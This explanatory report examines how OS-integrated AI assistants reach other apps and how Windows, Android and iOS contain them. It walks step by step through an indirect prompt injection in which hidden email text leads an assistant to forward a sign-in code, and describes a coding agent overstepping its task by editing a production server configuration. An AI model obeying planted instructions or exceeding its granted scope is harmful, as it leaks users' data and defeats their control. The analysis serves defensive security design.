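# AI assistants built into operating systems and the boundary between system and application security

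## How operating systems keep programs apart, and what an assistant changes

An AI assistant built into an operating system is a program that answers a user's requests by reading from other applications on the device and acting in them. Microsoft is building one into Windows, Apple into iOS and macOS, and Google into Android. Earlier assistants mostly set timers and looked things up. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked the new Siri to plan a party around a World Cup match. Siri took the fixtures from the web, searched the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, wrote an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. A task like that needs access to mail, photographs, messages and calendars. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that Apple had spent years walling these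 off.

Platform owners are the companies that make and update operating systems. An assistant that acts is an agent, meaning software in which a language model (a program that reads and generates text) chooses and carries out a series of actions. The model provider is the company that builds or runs the model, and it may not be the platform owner. A built-in assistant differs from other software because it has deep access, meaning access to the screen, personal data and actions of other applications that an ordinary application does not get. Judging the risks of that access requires knowing how operating systems keep programs apart.

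### The kernel and the file check

MIT's *OS design* (2025), a set of lecture notes, starts with a machine that has no operating system, where applications run directly on the hardware. This is efficient and flexible, but a buggy application can write into another's memory, and one program can take up the whole processor or fill the disk.

Operating systems usually keep programs apart with a kernel, which *Operating system interfaces*, a textbook chapter about a small teaching system, defines as a special program that provides services to running programs. Each running program is a process with its own memory for instructions and data. When a process needs something outside that memory, such as a file, it makes a system call, which passes control to the kernel. The kernel carries out the request or refuses it, then returns control to the process. Hardware enforces this separation. According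 to the University of San Francisco's *OS Kernel* (2026), a modern system relies on a processor with more than one privilege mode, a memory unit that gives each process its own address space, and a single instruction that enters the kernel in a controlled way. An ordinary program cannot switch to the privileged mode and keep running its own code.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the picture that the field still uses, in which an impenetrable wall surrounds each object that needs protection and a guard stands at its only door. The guard must check every access to every object, a rule they named complete mediation, and must reliably identify whoever is at the door.

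Windows shows what the guard does in practice. When a user logs on with the right password, Windows produces an access token, a record of the user's account, groups and privileges, and, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. A file carries a list of entries, each of which allows or denies certain rights to a certain account or group. When a program tries to open the file, Windows goes through the entries in order and compares them with the token, in the procedure that Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* sets out:

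1. If an entry denies any of the requested rights to an identity in the token, the check ends and Windows refuses.
2. If the entries read so far together allow everything the program requested, the check ends and Windows opens the file.
3. If the list runs out before either happens, Windows refuses.

Because the check stops early, the order of entries matters. A denial at the top of the list overrides a permission further down. A file with no list is open to everyone. The check compares the identities in the token with the rights on the list and does not consider the reason for the request.

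### Desktops, phones and the size of the trusted part

On a traditional desktop, the token identifies a person. A word processor, a game and a piece of malware that the same person starts all carry the same token, so each can open whatever that person can open. Windows lets developers create restricted tokens with fewer rights, but by default a program inherits the user's token. This default fits badly with least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. For example, a game can read the user's tax returns even though it doesn't need them.

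Phones changed the unit of protection from the person to the application. Android adapted the Unix method of keeping users out of one another's files by giving each application its own user ID and process, as Android's *Application Sandbox* explains. If application A tries to read application B's data, the kernel blocks it. This restricted environment, called a sandbox, stops a program from reaching files, devices or other programs without permission. Google has since tightened it. Android 8 limited which system calls applications could make, Android 9 put newer applications under individual mandatory rules that they could not loosen, and Android 10 removed most of their direct view of shared storage. An attacker generally has to defeat the kernel to break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone.

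Apple's design is much the same. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that every third-party application runs in a sandbox with its own home directory and can reach other information only through services that the operating system provides. Permissions grant an application particular forms of access, such as to the contacts or the camera. Some of this access also depends on entitlements, which are rights that a digital signature fixes into an application so that nobody can alter them later. Apple's own system programs use entitlements extensively for operations that would otherwise need the all-powerful administrator account. The platform owner's software has therefore long had access that other software lacks, and a built-in assistant is a new addition to this privileged software.

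A trust boundary is a line between components that do not trust each other equally, where one side must check the data or requests that arrive from the other. On a phone, one such boundary surrounds each application, and another separates all applications from the kernel. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the guarantee that one application cannot read another's files, that base includes the kernel. According to lecture slides from MIT, the kernel must be correct, treat applications as suspect, and validate every argument they pass to it, and any bug in it could give an attacker a way through. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough for reviewers to read line by line, since ordinary use rarely reveals security flaws.

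### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Separating programs gives little protection if a program with access to a file takes instructions from someone who shouldn't have that access. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use in a file there, so they gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing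 records.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. At Tymshare, the system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and the check succeeded, as UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* point out. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file.

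The obvious fixes don't work. The compiler cannot reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to write elsewhere. It cannot reject the billing file by name, because SYSX holds other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. Adding conditions to the operating system's rule for opening a file made matters worse. By Hardy's last count, the rule contained fourteen logical operators.

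Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having that ticket. This solves the problem for a compiler because its code determines which ticket it uses to write the statistics and which it uses to write the debugging text. An agent is a harder case because a model picks the ticket after reading text from several people at once.

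### One unread message

In the agents described by Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, the surrounding software builds a list of messages, starting with standing instructions and the user's request, and gives the whole list to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, a request to run a function such as "search mail", the software runs it, adds the result to the list and gives the longer list to the model. This repeats until the task is done. Anything a tool fetches therefore ends up in the same list as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, OpenClaw and three of its relatives, and found that all four kept trusted and untrusted text in one shared context, which they count as a violation of process isolation. The study did not include Siri or Copilot, but Scientific American describes the same mixing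 in phone assistants, where text from an email can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions.

This permits an attack that Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The model takes text in an email, document, web page or screen as an instruction, so the attacker only has to put words where the model will read them and never touches the victim's device. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to list a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to ignore the request and report a perfect fit. The trusted prompt and the untrusted CV are both written in English sentences.

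Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail. One message, from a stranger, ends with an instruction to find the most recent message with a sign-in code and forward it to a given address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the user doesn't see it. This is realistic, as Greshake and colleagues found that hidden text on a web page could steer the chatbot in Microsoft's browser. Suppose also that the user has earlier allowed the assistant to read and send mail, and that no further safeguard intervenes.

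1. The assistant requests the unread messages. The system compares the assistant's identity with the rights on the mailbox. The user has granted access, so the check passes.
2. The assistant opens a connection to the model provider's server. It has permission to use the network, so the check passes.
3. The model processes the request and the twelve messages as one text. The phone's kernel receives no request at this point and has nothing to check.
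4. The model's output is a call to search the mail for a sign-in code. The assistant already has the right to read mail, and the check passes.
5. The model's output is a call to send that code to the stranger's address. The assistant has the right to send mail, and the check passes.
6. The user sees a neat summary of the morning's messages.

Every access check worked as designed. The assistant was correctly identified and held every right it used. The failure occurred when the model read an email and treated a stranger's sentence as a request, because no access list applies to text as the model reads it. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, but the email attack is harder to check for. The Tymshare user entered a bad file name where a file name was expected, so the system at least had a name to examine. The stranger's sentence was part of the ordinary text of an email, so the system had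 no comparable item to check.

An ordinary mail program also has the right to read and send everything, and no kernel supervises what it does with that right. This is a long-standing problem. Saltzer and Schroeder already separated the release of information to a program from control over what happens to it afterwards, and wrote that systems attempting the second were rare and incomplete. But a mail program's behaviour comes from its developer's code, so a stranger's message can change it only through a bug, which the developer can fix. An assistant exists to follow instructions in ordinary language, and an attacker exploits that same ability, which the product needs in order to work.

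Narrower permissions would help in part. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate account for agents, which lets the kernel distinguish the agent from the user and deny it files that the user could open. Under least privilege, the agent could also be limited to the rights each task needs, so it couldn't send anything while writing a summary. But the same assistant has to answer mail at other times, so some component has to determine which task is under way and which rights it needs. If that component is the model, a sentence in a stranger's message can influence the permissions too. Designers can set the permissions before the model reads anything hostile, or have the user confirm each message before it is sent; later sections discuss how well these measures work. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to this general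 kind of attack through a stranger's message. Microsoft patched the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

### The boundary before and after

Without an assistant, the operating system isolates applications from one another above a shared kernel, and they can exchange information only through channels the system provides. An assistant is a single program with access to many of these isolated applications, and the model it relies on may be designed by another company or run in another company's data center.

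| Party | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Trusts no application and checks each request. | Checks each request as before, but depends on the model to request only what the user wanted, and on applications to describe their functions accurately. |
| Applications | Trust the kernel to keep other programs out of their data. | Also depend on the operating system to limit what the assistant takes from them, and on the model provider not to keep or misuse it. |
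| Model provider | Has no part in the arrangement. | Depends on the operating system to send only what the user has allowed and to enforce limits on the model's actions, and on applications to show which text came from outsiders. |

Apple's case illustrates the last row. Bloomberg reported that Apple's largest model derives from a version of Google's Gemini, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year. The Information reported that some of the processing might run in Google's data centres. Apple distinguishes this arrangement from Google's consumer AI services. Even so, an iPhone owner who once had to trust Apple and the makers of a few applications now has more companies to consider.

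Whether the model has joined the trusted computing base depends on the guarantee. The kernel still prevents one application from reading another's files directly, so the model is not part of the trusted base for that guarantee. In the mail example, however, the model is part of the base for the guarantee that a sign-in code leaves the phone only when its owner wants it to, because that guarantee failed when the model erred. This addition is uncomfortable because reviewers are supposed to be able to read the trusted base line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against mechanisms that many users share and all depend on, since each is a possible path for information between users. They were thinking of human users, but applications have taken that place on a phone, and the assistant is such a mechanism for them.

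Much recent engineering tries to keep the model out of the trusted part of the system. Microsoft's October 2026 post *Microsoft Execution Containers*, about software that sets an agent's limits from outside, says, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." *Right to History* (2026) goes further by treating the agent as untrusted from the start, with a small kernel that keeps a reliable record of the agent's behaviour, good or bad. Both designs can restrict or document the theft of the sign-in code, but they can't determine whether the user wanted a message sent from the fact that it was sent. To address that gap, *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a layer above the ordinary kernel that assesses what an agent's actions mean, with the system-call checks underneath as a backstop.

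### Who disagrees, and about what

Platform owners hold that the operating system is the right place to limit agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as letting agents do useful work without "the full authority of the user's session". Makers of private applications, such as the encrypted messenger Signal, object that an assistant with deep access can read data that their encryption protected in transit. Makers of rival assistants want the same access as the built-in assistant. Regulators, above all the European Commission, have to decide how far the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, obliges a platform owner to share that access. Apple cited the law as its reason for leaving the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch. Model providers supply the component that reads the text, and Google is both a model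 provider and a platform owner. Security researchers attack the products and propose fixes.

Their quarrels come down to five questions.

1. Can anyone reliably keep hostile text from steering the assistant?
2. Do permissions and approval prompts leave the user in control of what the assistant does?
3. Can a platform owner protect a stored record of the user's activity from intruders and from other software on the same machine?
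4. When the model runs in the cloud, must the user take the word of the company that runs it, or can technical evidence do the job?
5. Can an application refuse the assistant, and make the refusal stick?

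## How an assistant reads and operates other applications

The answers to all five questions depend on how the assistant accesses other applications, which it can do in four main ways. It can read the screen and press buttons as a person would. It can call functions that an application's developer has described to the operating system. It can use a connector, which is a small server that offers data and functions to agents. It can also search an index of the user's messages, mail, photos and files. One request can use several of these methods.

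### Reading the screen and pressing the buttons

Programs could operate other programs in this way long before language models. Screen readers, which speak the contents of a window aloud for blind users, need access to what is on the screen and a way to operate its controls for the user, so operating systems offer accessibility interfaces. Such an interface describes a window as a tree of elements, each with a type, a label and a position, such as a button labelled "Pay" or a text field containing an address. A program with access can read the tree and tell the system to press the button. On Android and macOS, the user has to switch on this access for each program. Windows lets most ordinary programs read the user's other windows, while iOS gives third-party applications no such view of one another. The tree also depends on the developer's labels, so if a developer has drawn a seating plan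 as one unlabelled picture, the tree contains almost no information about the seats.

Newer assistants take a picture of the screen instead, and a vision model, which accepts both images and text, locates the buttons. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* that Google made this a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, in June 2026. Developers had previously needed a dedicated model.

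On Android, Google's system for operating applications through their screens is Computer Control. Only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preinstalled can use it. Google's *Android Computer Control* sets out the procedure:

1. The assistant requests a session and names up to six applications that it wants to operate. It needs a privileged permission to make this request.
2. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may operate those applications.
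3. If the user agrees, Android runs the application on a virtual display in the background, much as it would when casting to a television.
4. The assistant captures the display, the model picks the next step, and the assistant sends a tap, a swipe or some text. This repeats until the task is done.
5. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a purchase, and the user can ask to take over.

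An assistant that works through the screen requires no work from the application's developer. It receives whatever the application displays, which may include a bank balance or a message from a third person that the task doesn't need. Because the user is already signed in, the assistant can also do anything the user can do in the application. The kernel still prevents the assistant from reading the application's files, but the screen often shows the same information.

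The application gets little help in telling the assistant from the user. A source-code analysis by the blogger utzcoz (2026) found that Android creates a virtual touchscreen, keyboard and directional pad for each session. A swipe consists of a touch, eleven small movements 50 milliseconds apart and a release, and the movements speed up and slow down as a finger's would. Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes how the same family of software injects input from a remote device as if it were a connected peripheral. An application might detect that it is running on a virtual display, but casting also creates one. Google's guide gives developers no way to identify a tap as Gemini's, so a café's application would treat the assistant's order as the customer's.

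According to utzcoz, Android does not start a session while the phone is locked, and in a strict mode it opens only the applications that the assistant named at the start. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), a post for Google's Android developers, explained that the user can follow progress through notifications or a live view. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found a "Screen automation" setting with three choices: always allow, don't allow, and ask every time, which was the default.

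Judging a single tap is much harder because the assistant asks only to touch a point on the screen, and the same point may be a Cancel button on one screen and a Pay button on the next. To tell which it is, a checker has to interpret the screen image, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is checking.

### Declared actions

A declared action is an operation that a developer has described to the system so that an assistant can call it. Google's version is AppFunctions, which works on Android 16 and later, and Apple's is App Intents.

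Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who says "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM". The developer of a to-do application has already written a function that takes a title, a time and a place, marked it as available to agents, and described it in plain English. A software library lists the marked functions in a file, which Android uses to build its registry. When the user speaks, the assistant searches the registry, chooses the function and fills in the three inputs. The application's own code then creates the task and returns it to the assistant.

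The assistant receives only what the function returns, and the developer decides how much that is. One of Google's other examples is a mail function that takes a search phrase and returns summaries of every matching message. An application that declares this function lets the assistant search the whole mailbox, although the assistant never accesses the mailbox file.

The operating system can check every call made by this route because every call passes through it. According to utzcoz, Android verifies the caller's identity, applies any policy an employer has set, checks the caller's permission and confirms that the function is switched on before it contacts the application. It then gives the application the name and signing details of the calling program. Afterwards it records which agent called which application, and when, in a log that it keeps for seven days. Because the application receives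 the caller's identity, it can treat the assistant differently from the user. For example, it could let an assistant read a delivery date but require a person to change the delivery address.

An application that has identified the assistant as the caller still does not know who wanted the action. A request can be labeled as requested by the user or triggered by a schedule, but the assistant supplies the label. If a sentence in a stranger's email steers the assistant, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described, and the application still receives a correctly signed call from a program authorized to make it.

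Apple's design is similar in that the application's own code carries out the action. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* shows input passing to a method that the application's developer has written. The large difference is that Apple also publishes schemas, which are templates for common actions such as sending a message or creating a note, and has trained Siri to recognise them. In Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a talk for developers, an engineer fitted the messaging function of a sample origami application to the matching schema. She could then ask Siri to text a friend about pizza. Siri asked "Ready to send it?" and waited for a yes.

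Apple's *App Intents updates* lists ways for developers to request confirmation only under certain conditions, prompt users before destructive or sensitive actions on shared items, and let users reverse an action afterwards.

Schemas cover only the activities Apple has thought of. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread started by zulfishah on Apple's developer forum, one developer pointed to Apple's own sample hiking application, which is organised around trails. No schema covered trails, so a user could not ask Siri to choose one. Another developer reported that Apple's engineers had confirmed in a question session that Siri could find items outside the schemas but could act only through them.

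The same developer proposed a way around the rule but had not tested it. An application could include its own agent and present it to Siri as a message recipient. Siri could then pass any instruction to that agent through the ordinary messaging schema. If this works, a check on Siri's side would detect only a harmless-looking text message, while the consequences would depend on the application's agent.

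Apple has since begun to relax the limit. In November 2026, it released a developer preview with custom application actions and multi-step skills (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*). Developers can test these internally now and submit them to the App Store in the spring.

### Connectors

Connectors use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The software gives this list to the model, and the server runs whichever tool the model picks. A developer has to write and maintain the server, but one server can work with many assistants.

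A connector closely resembles a declared action, and Google describes AppFunctions as the equivalent of MCP tools on a phone. The main difference is where the code runs. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends a remote server for companies that want to reach users on both Android and other platforms. Such a server can offer only what the company's own computers hold. An AppFunction can read an unsent draft that exists only on the phone, but a remote connector can't reach it unless the application uploads it first.

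The source of authority also differs. A remote connector usually relies on an access token that the user grants by signing in to the service, and the service can limit the token, for instance to reading. The phone's permissions don't affect what the connector can do, because the phone only carries network traffic. A connector on the user's own desktop computer is often an ordinary program with the user's full access to files, even if the only tool it lists is "search notes".

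In either case, the application or service receives the assistant's requests through a separate interface with its own credentials, so it can usually distinguish them from the user's clicks. Both the server and the assistant's software can check each request. The platform owner can also put a proxy between the two, as Microsoft does in Windows.

Phone platforms have been slower to adopt MCP directly. Google added it as an experimental feature to the Android version of AI Edge Gallery, an application for trying out models on a phone, arguing that a model needs a standard way to reach beyond the application's sandbox. Apple supports MCP in Xcode, its tool for programmers. GitHub and Figma were the first companies to offer connections for Xcode that install in one step. Siri still reaches other applications through App Intents and the Spotlight index.

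### The index of personal data

An index lets an assistant find something without opening the application it came from. Apple's Spotlight semantic index matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about a dessert can turn up a message about cookies. In its announcement of the new Siri, Apple (2026) gave the examples of finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and a restaurant that a friend had recommended by text.

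Apple's own applications already contribute to the index, and other developers can choose to do so by describing their content as entities, such as a message, a contact or a conversation, and submitting these to Spotlight. Apple's engineer did this for the origami application and then, with the application closed, asked Siri who was coming to origami night. Siri answered with four names from the application's chat. Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that Siri could already draw on third-party applications in a July test version of iOS 27.

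The application plays no part in the search itself. It has handed over a copy beforehand, so no request reaches it when the user asks a question, and it has nothing to inspect or refuse at that moment. A developer's only real opportunity for a check comes earlier, in deciding what to submit and in removing it from the index when the user deletes the original. After that, control passes to the operating system. (Recall, the Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of the user's activity, builds it from pictures of the screen and does not wait for developers to submit anything.)

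An index lets an assistant draw on mail, messages and photos from several sandboxes to answer one question, though it does not let the assistant take actions. The results may include text from other people that the user has never read.

### The watch party, step by step

Apple's demonstration in June 2026 combined several of these routes. Apple calls the layer that coordinates them the system orchestrator. According to Scientific American, it manages the flow of data among the index, the information on the screen and the tools that act inside applications. The App Toolbox identifies which features of the installed applications could serve a request. Apple did not say which component handled each step on stage, but its descriptions suggest the following sequence.

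1. The presenter asked about the World Cup, and Siri fetched the schedule from the web. Creative Strategies' *WWDC 2026* (2026), an analyst's account, says that such requests can go through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models on servers.
2. The presenter asked for help with a watch party for one match. Siri suggested dishes from the two countries that were playing.
3. The presenter asked about a dessert from a recent event. Siri found the coconut cookies in the Messages history, which is a job for the Spotlight index.
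4. The presenter told Siri to "bring this together", and the model made a menu out of the web results and the private message. This step needed no other application.
5. The presenter asked Siri to share the plan with friends and include the menu. The App Toolbox would supply an action for sending a message, and Siri wrote a draft.

Low and Bell (2026) noted in *WWDC 2026*, a live report from the event, that the draft message appeared with buttons to send or edit it. These buttons were the only visible check in the sequence. The presenter could read the message before sending it, but Siri had searched the Messages history without showing which messages it looked at.

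Onscreen awareness is Apple's term for Siri's ability to use what is on the display. The party example didn't obviously require it. Apple's announcement illustrates it with a text about a potluck, where the user asks Siri what to bring and then has it add a recipe to the Notes application. Developers can make onscreen awareness more precise with View Annotations, which link each part of a window to an entity. When the engineer in the origami demonstration said "send this photo to Kevin", Siri used the annotation to identify the photo she meant.

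### What Gemini can do on Android

Google offers all the routes into an application except a system-wide index. Its developer guides describe no equivalent to Spotlight's role in Siri. According to the guides, developers are "fully in control" with AppFunctions or a remote MCP server, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

AppFunctions first reached users through partnerships. On Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery and see them in the Gemini application. By February 2026, Gemini could also use declared functions in calendar, notes and task applications from several manufacturers. In May, *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) described a private preview in which Gemini could send messages and start voice calls through the Korean messenger KakaoTalk. Other developers can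 now apply to a developer preview, but until their integration is published, only their registered testers can use it with Gemini. Android lets an application call its own functions freely, but only authorised system assistants can call functions in other applications.

Screen control has spread faster. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, reports that Google started in March 2026 with six food-delivery and ride-hailing applications on the Galaxy S26, and later the Pixel 10. In July Google cited more than 40 applications, and in November it announced an expansion to the UK, India and Japan. The actual list, which Siddiqui found on a phone, held 114 applications in the stable version of Android 17, eight more than two days earlier, and a test version added another 20. Google sends the list from its servers. Each entry pairs an application's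 name with its signing certificate, so a fake application can't qualify by using the same name.

Siddiqui asked Gemini to order from a restaurant on Zomato, an Indian delivery service. Gemini got past an unexpected screen about dark mode, found the dish, chose the right portion size and put it in the basket, then left the payment to the user. Gemini could not operate Zomato's rival Swiggy, which was not on the list. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list but did not yet work. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used the feature for groceries, food and rides in late November and found it imperfect but futuristic.

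Google has also connected Gemini to more services. Android Authority's *Gemini's next wave of app integrations focuses on productivity, entertainment, and lifestyle* (2026) listed OpenTable, Ticketmaster and Pandora among the additions in August.

Apple's features are at an earlier stage in several respects. Apple opened the new Siri to developers in June and scheduled a beta release to users for later in 2026. AppleInsider reports that Siri's control of Apple apps will not expand before spring 2027 (*Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027*, 2026).

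| Feature | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini operating listed applications through the screen | In use on recent Galaxy and Pixel phones in selected countries; Google launched it as a beta |
| Gemini calling AppFunctions in partners' applications | In use, for example with Samsung Gallery |
| Gemini calling AppFunctions in other developers' applications | Developer preview |
| Siri searching personal data and acting through Apple's schemas | Open to developers since June; Apple scheduled a user beta for later in 2026 |
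| Siri using custom actions and multi-step skills | Developer preview since November; App Store submissions open in spring 2027 |
| Wider Siri control of Apple's own applications | Not before spring 2027 |

### The trade-off between coverage and control

A declared action has defined inputs that a checker can examine. Suppose a bank declares a payment function that takes an amount and a payee. A simple rule can refuse any payment above £50, or any payment to someone the user has never paid before, regardless of why the model requested it. A £40 payment to a familiar payee would still pass, even if a hostile email prompted it, but the rule limits the damage without relying on a model's judgement. The bank can also choose not to declare a function for closing an account.

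An assistant that relies on declared functions can do only what developers have written functions for, and on Apple's system each function has also had to match a schema. Vision models remove much of this work. On the day Apple announced the new Siri, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that Siri appeared to use vision models to extract information from the screen, which "neatly sidesteps the need for every existing application to ship custom code". He added that these models were much less mature in June 2024, when Apple first presented its plans for Apple Intelligence. He was describing how Siri reads applications. To act inside a third-party application, Siri still depends on declared actions, whereas Gemini uses the screen for both reading and acting.

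An assistant that operates an application through its screen also overrides choices the developer made. A shop may put a notice between the basket and the payment page so that a person will read it. Some of these notices are advertisements that few customers will mind skipping, but others, such as allergy warnings, protect the customer. An assistant trying to finish an order may tap past both kinds.

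In principle, screen control could reach nearly every application on the phone. Google currently excludes most of them by limiting Gemini to a list, but the list doesn't restrict what Gemini can do inside the applications it can open. Google presents AppFunctions as the better-controlled option and screen control as the way to handle everything that lacks an integration. This is convenient for users, but it weakens the declared functions as a safeguard. If a bank leaves account closure out of its AppFunctions but the assistant can still open the bank's application and tap the button, the omission does very little to prevent the assistant from closing an account.

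| | Screen and synthetic input | Declared actions | Connectors | Personal data index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the assistant receives** | Everything the application displays | What the function returns | What the server returns | Matching items from many applications |
| **Authority to act** | The user's, within the signed-in application | The declared functions only | The access token's, or the local program's | None; it only finds things |
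| **Developer's work** | None | Write and describe each function | Build and run a server | Describe content and submit it |
| **Can the application tell the assistant from the user?** | Not reliably | Yes on Android, which names the caller | Usually, from the credentials | No; the search doesn't involve it |
| **Where a check fits** | At the start of a session, at handover to the user, or in a model that interprets the screen | In the operating system before the call, and in the application's code | In the assistant's software, a proxy or the server | When the developer submits data, and when the system answers a search |

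## The case for letting the operating system contain the assistant

A developer can limit an assistant by declaring only some of an application's functions, but those limits fail if the assistant can use the application's screen. Limits inside the assistant are no safer, because they depend on a model that a stranger's email can steer. Containment puts the limits in software that the assistant doesn't control. Microsoft argues that this software should be the operating system, and it has spent more than a year building containment into Windows.

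### Why Microsoft wants the limits in Windows

People already run agents on their PCs, many of them from companies other than Microsoft. *Microsoft Execution Containers* describes customers who feel they must either give an agent unrestricted access and hope nothing goes wrong, or block it and lose the work it would have done. If Windows offered nothing better, most agents would run with the user's full access, as ordinary desktop programs do.

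Microsoft also holds that nobody can rely on a model to keep itself within bounds, because of both prompt injection and misjudgement. In its example of misjudgement, a developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent has to change the site's source files, and it may have to read the configuration of the production server, which runs the live site, to understand how the site is deployed. It might then choose to edit the configuration as the fastest way to finish, and break the live site. Such an edit can look reasonable given the agent's task and still go beyond what the developer meant to allow. Microsoft's rule that an agent can't be its own security authority covers both prompt injection and misjudgement.

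*Applications and DLLs don't have privileges; users do*, an older post by Raymond, a Microsoft engineer with more than 30 years on Windows, gives a technical reason for enforcing limits below the agent. Untrusted code that gets into a process can pause it just before a sensitive call, change the parameters and let it continue. A check inside the process therefore can't stop that code, and a rule that applications must ask the user's permission first can't be a security rule. Raymond writes that "The application running as the user is the user." Many agents run code that a model wrote a moment earlier, so they are badly placed to enforce rules on themselves. The kernel can enforce those rules, and one mechanism there could serve every agent on the machine.

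Companies other than Microsoft already contain their own agents, which complicates the last step of the argument. Holmwood (2026) notes in *MXC Internals* that OpenAI's Codex command-line tool uses the sandboxing features of macOS and Linux, and that Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its agent inside a complete Linux virtual machine with a list of permitted network addresses. An agent's maker can evidently choose sensible limits without the platform owner's help, but both companies still need an operating system or a virtual machine to enforce those limits. The argument is therefore a strong case for building enforcement into the operating system, but a weaker one for letting the platform owner decide what each agent may do.

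### A separate account and desktop

Microsoft first applied these ideas to Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a PC's applications to do jobs such as organising files or sending emails. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the setup that volunteer testers began to receive in November 2025. The setup is off until an administrator of the PC turns it on. Windows then gives each agent its own account, without administrative rights, and the agent's processes run with that account's token instead of the user's.

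The agent works in an agent workspace, which in the preview was a second Windows session with its own desktop. The agent could use applications there while the user kept working in the first session, and it had only a limited view of the user's activity. Microsoft preferred this to a full virtual machine because it used fewer resources for common tasks. Because Windows treated the agent as a second user, people who tried to shut down the PC could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

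The first preview allowed agents broad access. Once an administrator turned the setting on, an agent could get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For many people, those folders hold nearly every personal file on the machine. The only way to withhold them was to turn the whole feature off. The agent could also use any application installed for all users and any folder open to every signed-in account. The setting applied to everyone with an account on the PC, including people who had never asked for an agent.

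By December 2025, Microsoft had narrowed this in newer preview builds. Windows now asked before an agent opened the six folders, and each agent had its own settings page with three choices:

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the folders whenever it needs them.
- **Ask every time:** Windows asks the user at each request.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses.

This is an improvement, since an agent installed for one job no longer receives the folders automatically. But each choice still covers all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to rename files in Downloads also lets it read the tax returns in Documents. In the same document, Microsoft wrote that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and a permanent grant over six folders falls far short of that. Access to applications stayed broad by default, although a user can narrow it by installing an application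 only for particular people or agents. Asking every time helps only if people read the question, which a later section examines.

A separate account also makes an agent less useful. Saved sign-ins and application data mostly sit in the user's own profile, where the agent's account can't reach them. Before the agent can order groceries or answer mail, someone has to sign it in or share more with it. Each time, the added access makes the agent more capable but also increases the damage it could do if it followed a hostile instruction.

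### Connectors and the record of who did what

The workspace would offer little protection if an agent could bypass it through a connector, which on a desktop PC often has the same access to files as its user. Windows has an on-device registry where developers register their connectors and agents look them up. Microsoft has built a proxy into the registry that sits between the agent and the connector, handles consent and auditing, and enforces limits. Since the December 2025 builds, registered connectors also run inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows asks the user before letting an agent run them. If a connector lists only "search notes" but its code tries to read something else, the agent account's limits should still apply.

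The proxy can check only the calls that pass through it. If an agent starts an unregistered connector itself or calls a remote service directly over the network, its calls bypass the proxy. Those cases need another limit, such as a restriction on which programs the agent may start or which addresses it may contact.

Separate accounts also make the records more accurate. When a program runs under the user's token, Windows records its actions as the user's. If an agent deletes a folder of invoices overnight, the log attributes the deletion to the employee. Microsoft's stated principles for Windows agents include making an agent's actions always distinguishable from the user's, having agents log their activity, and letting Windows verify those actions with a tamper-evident audit log.

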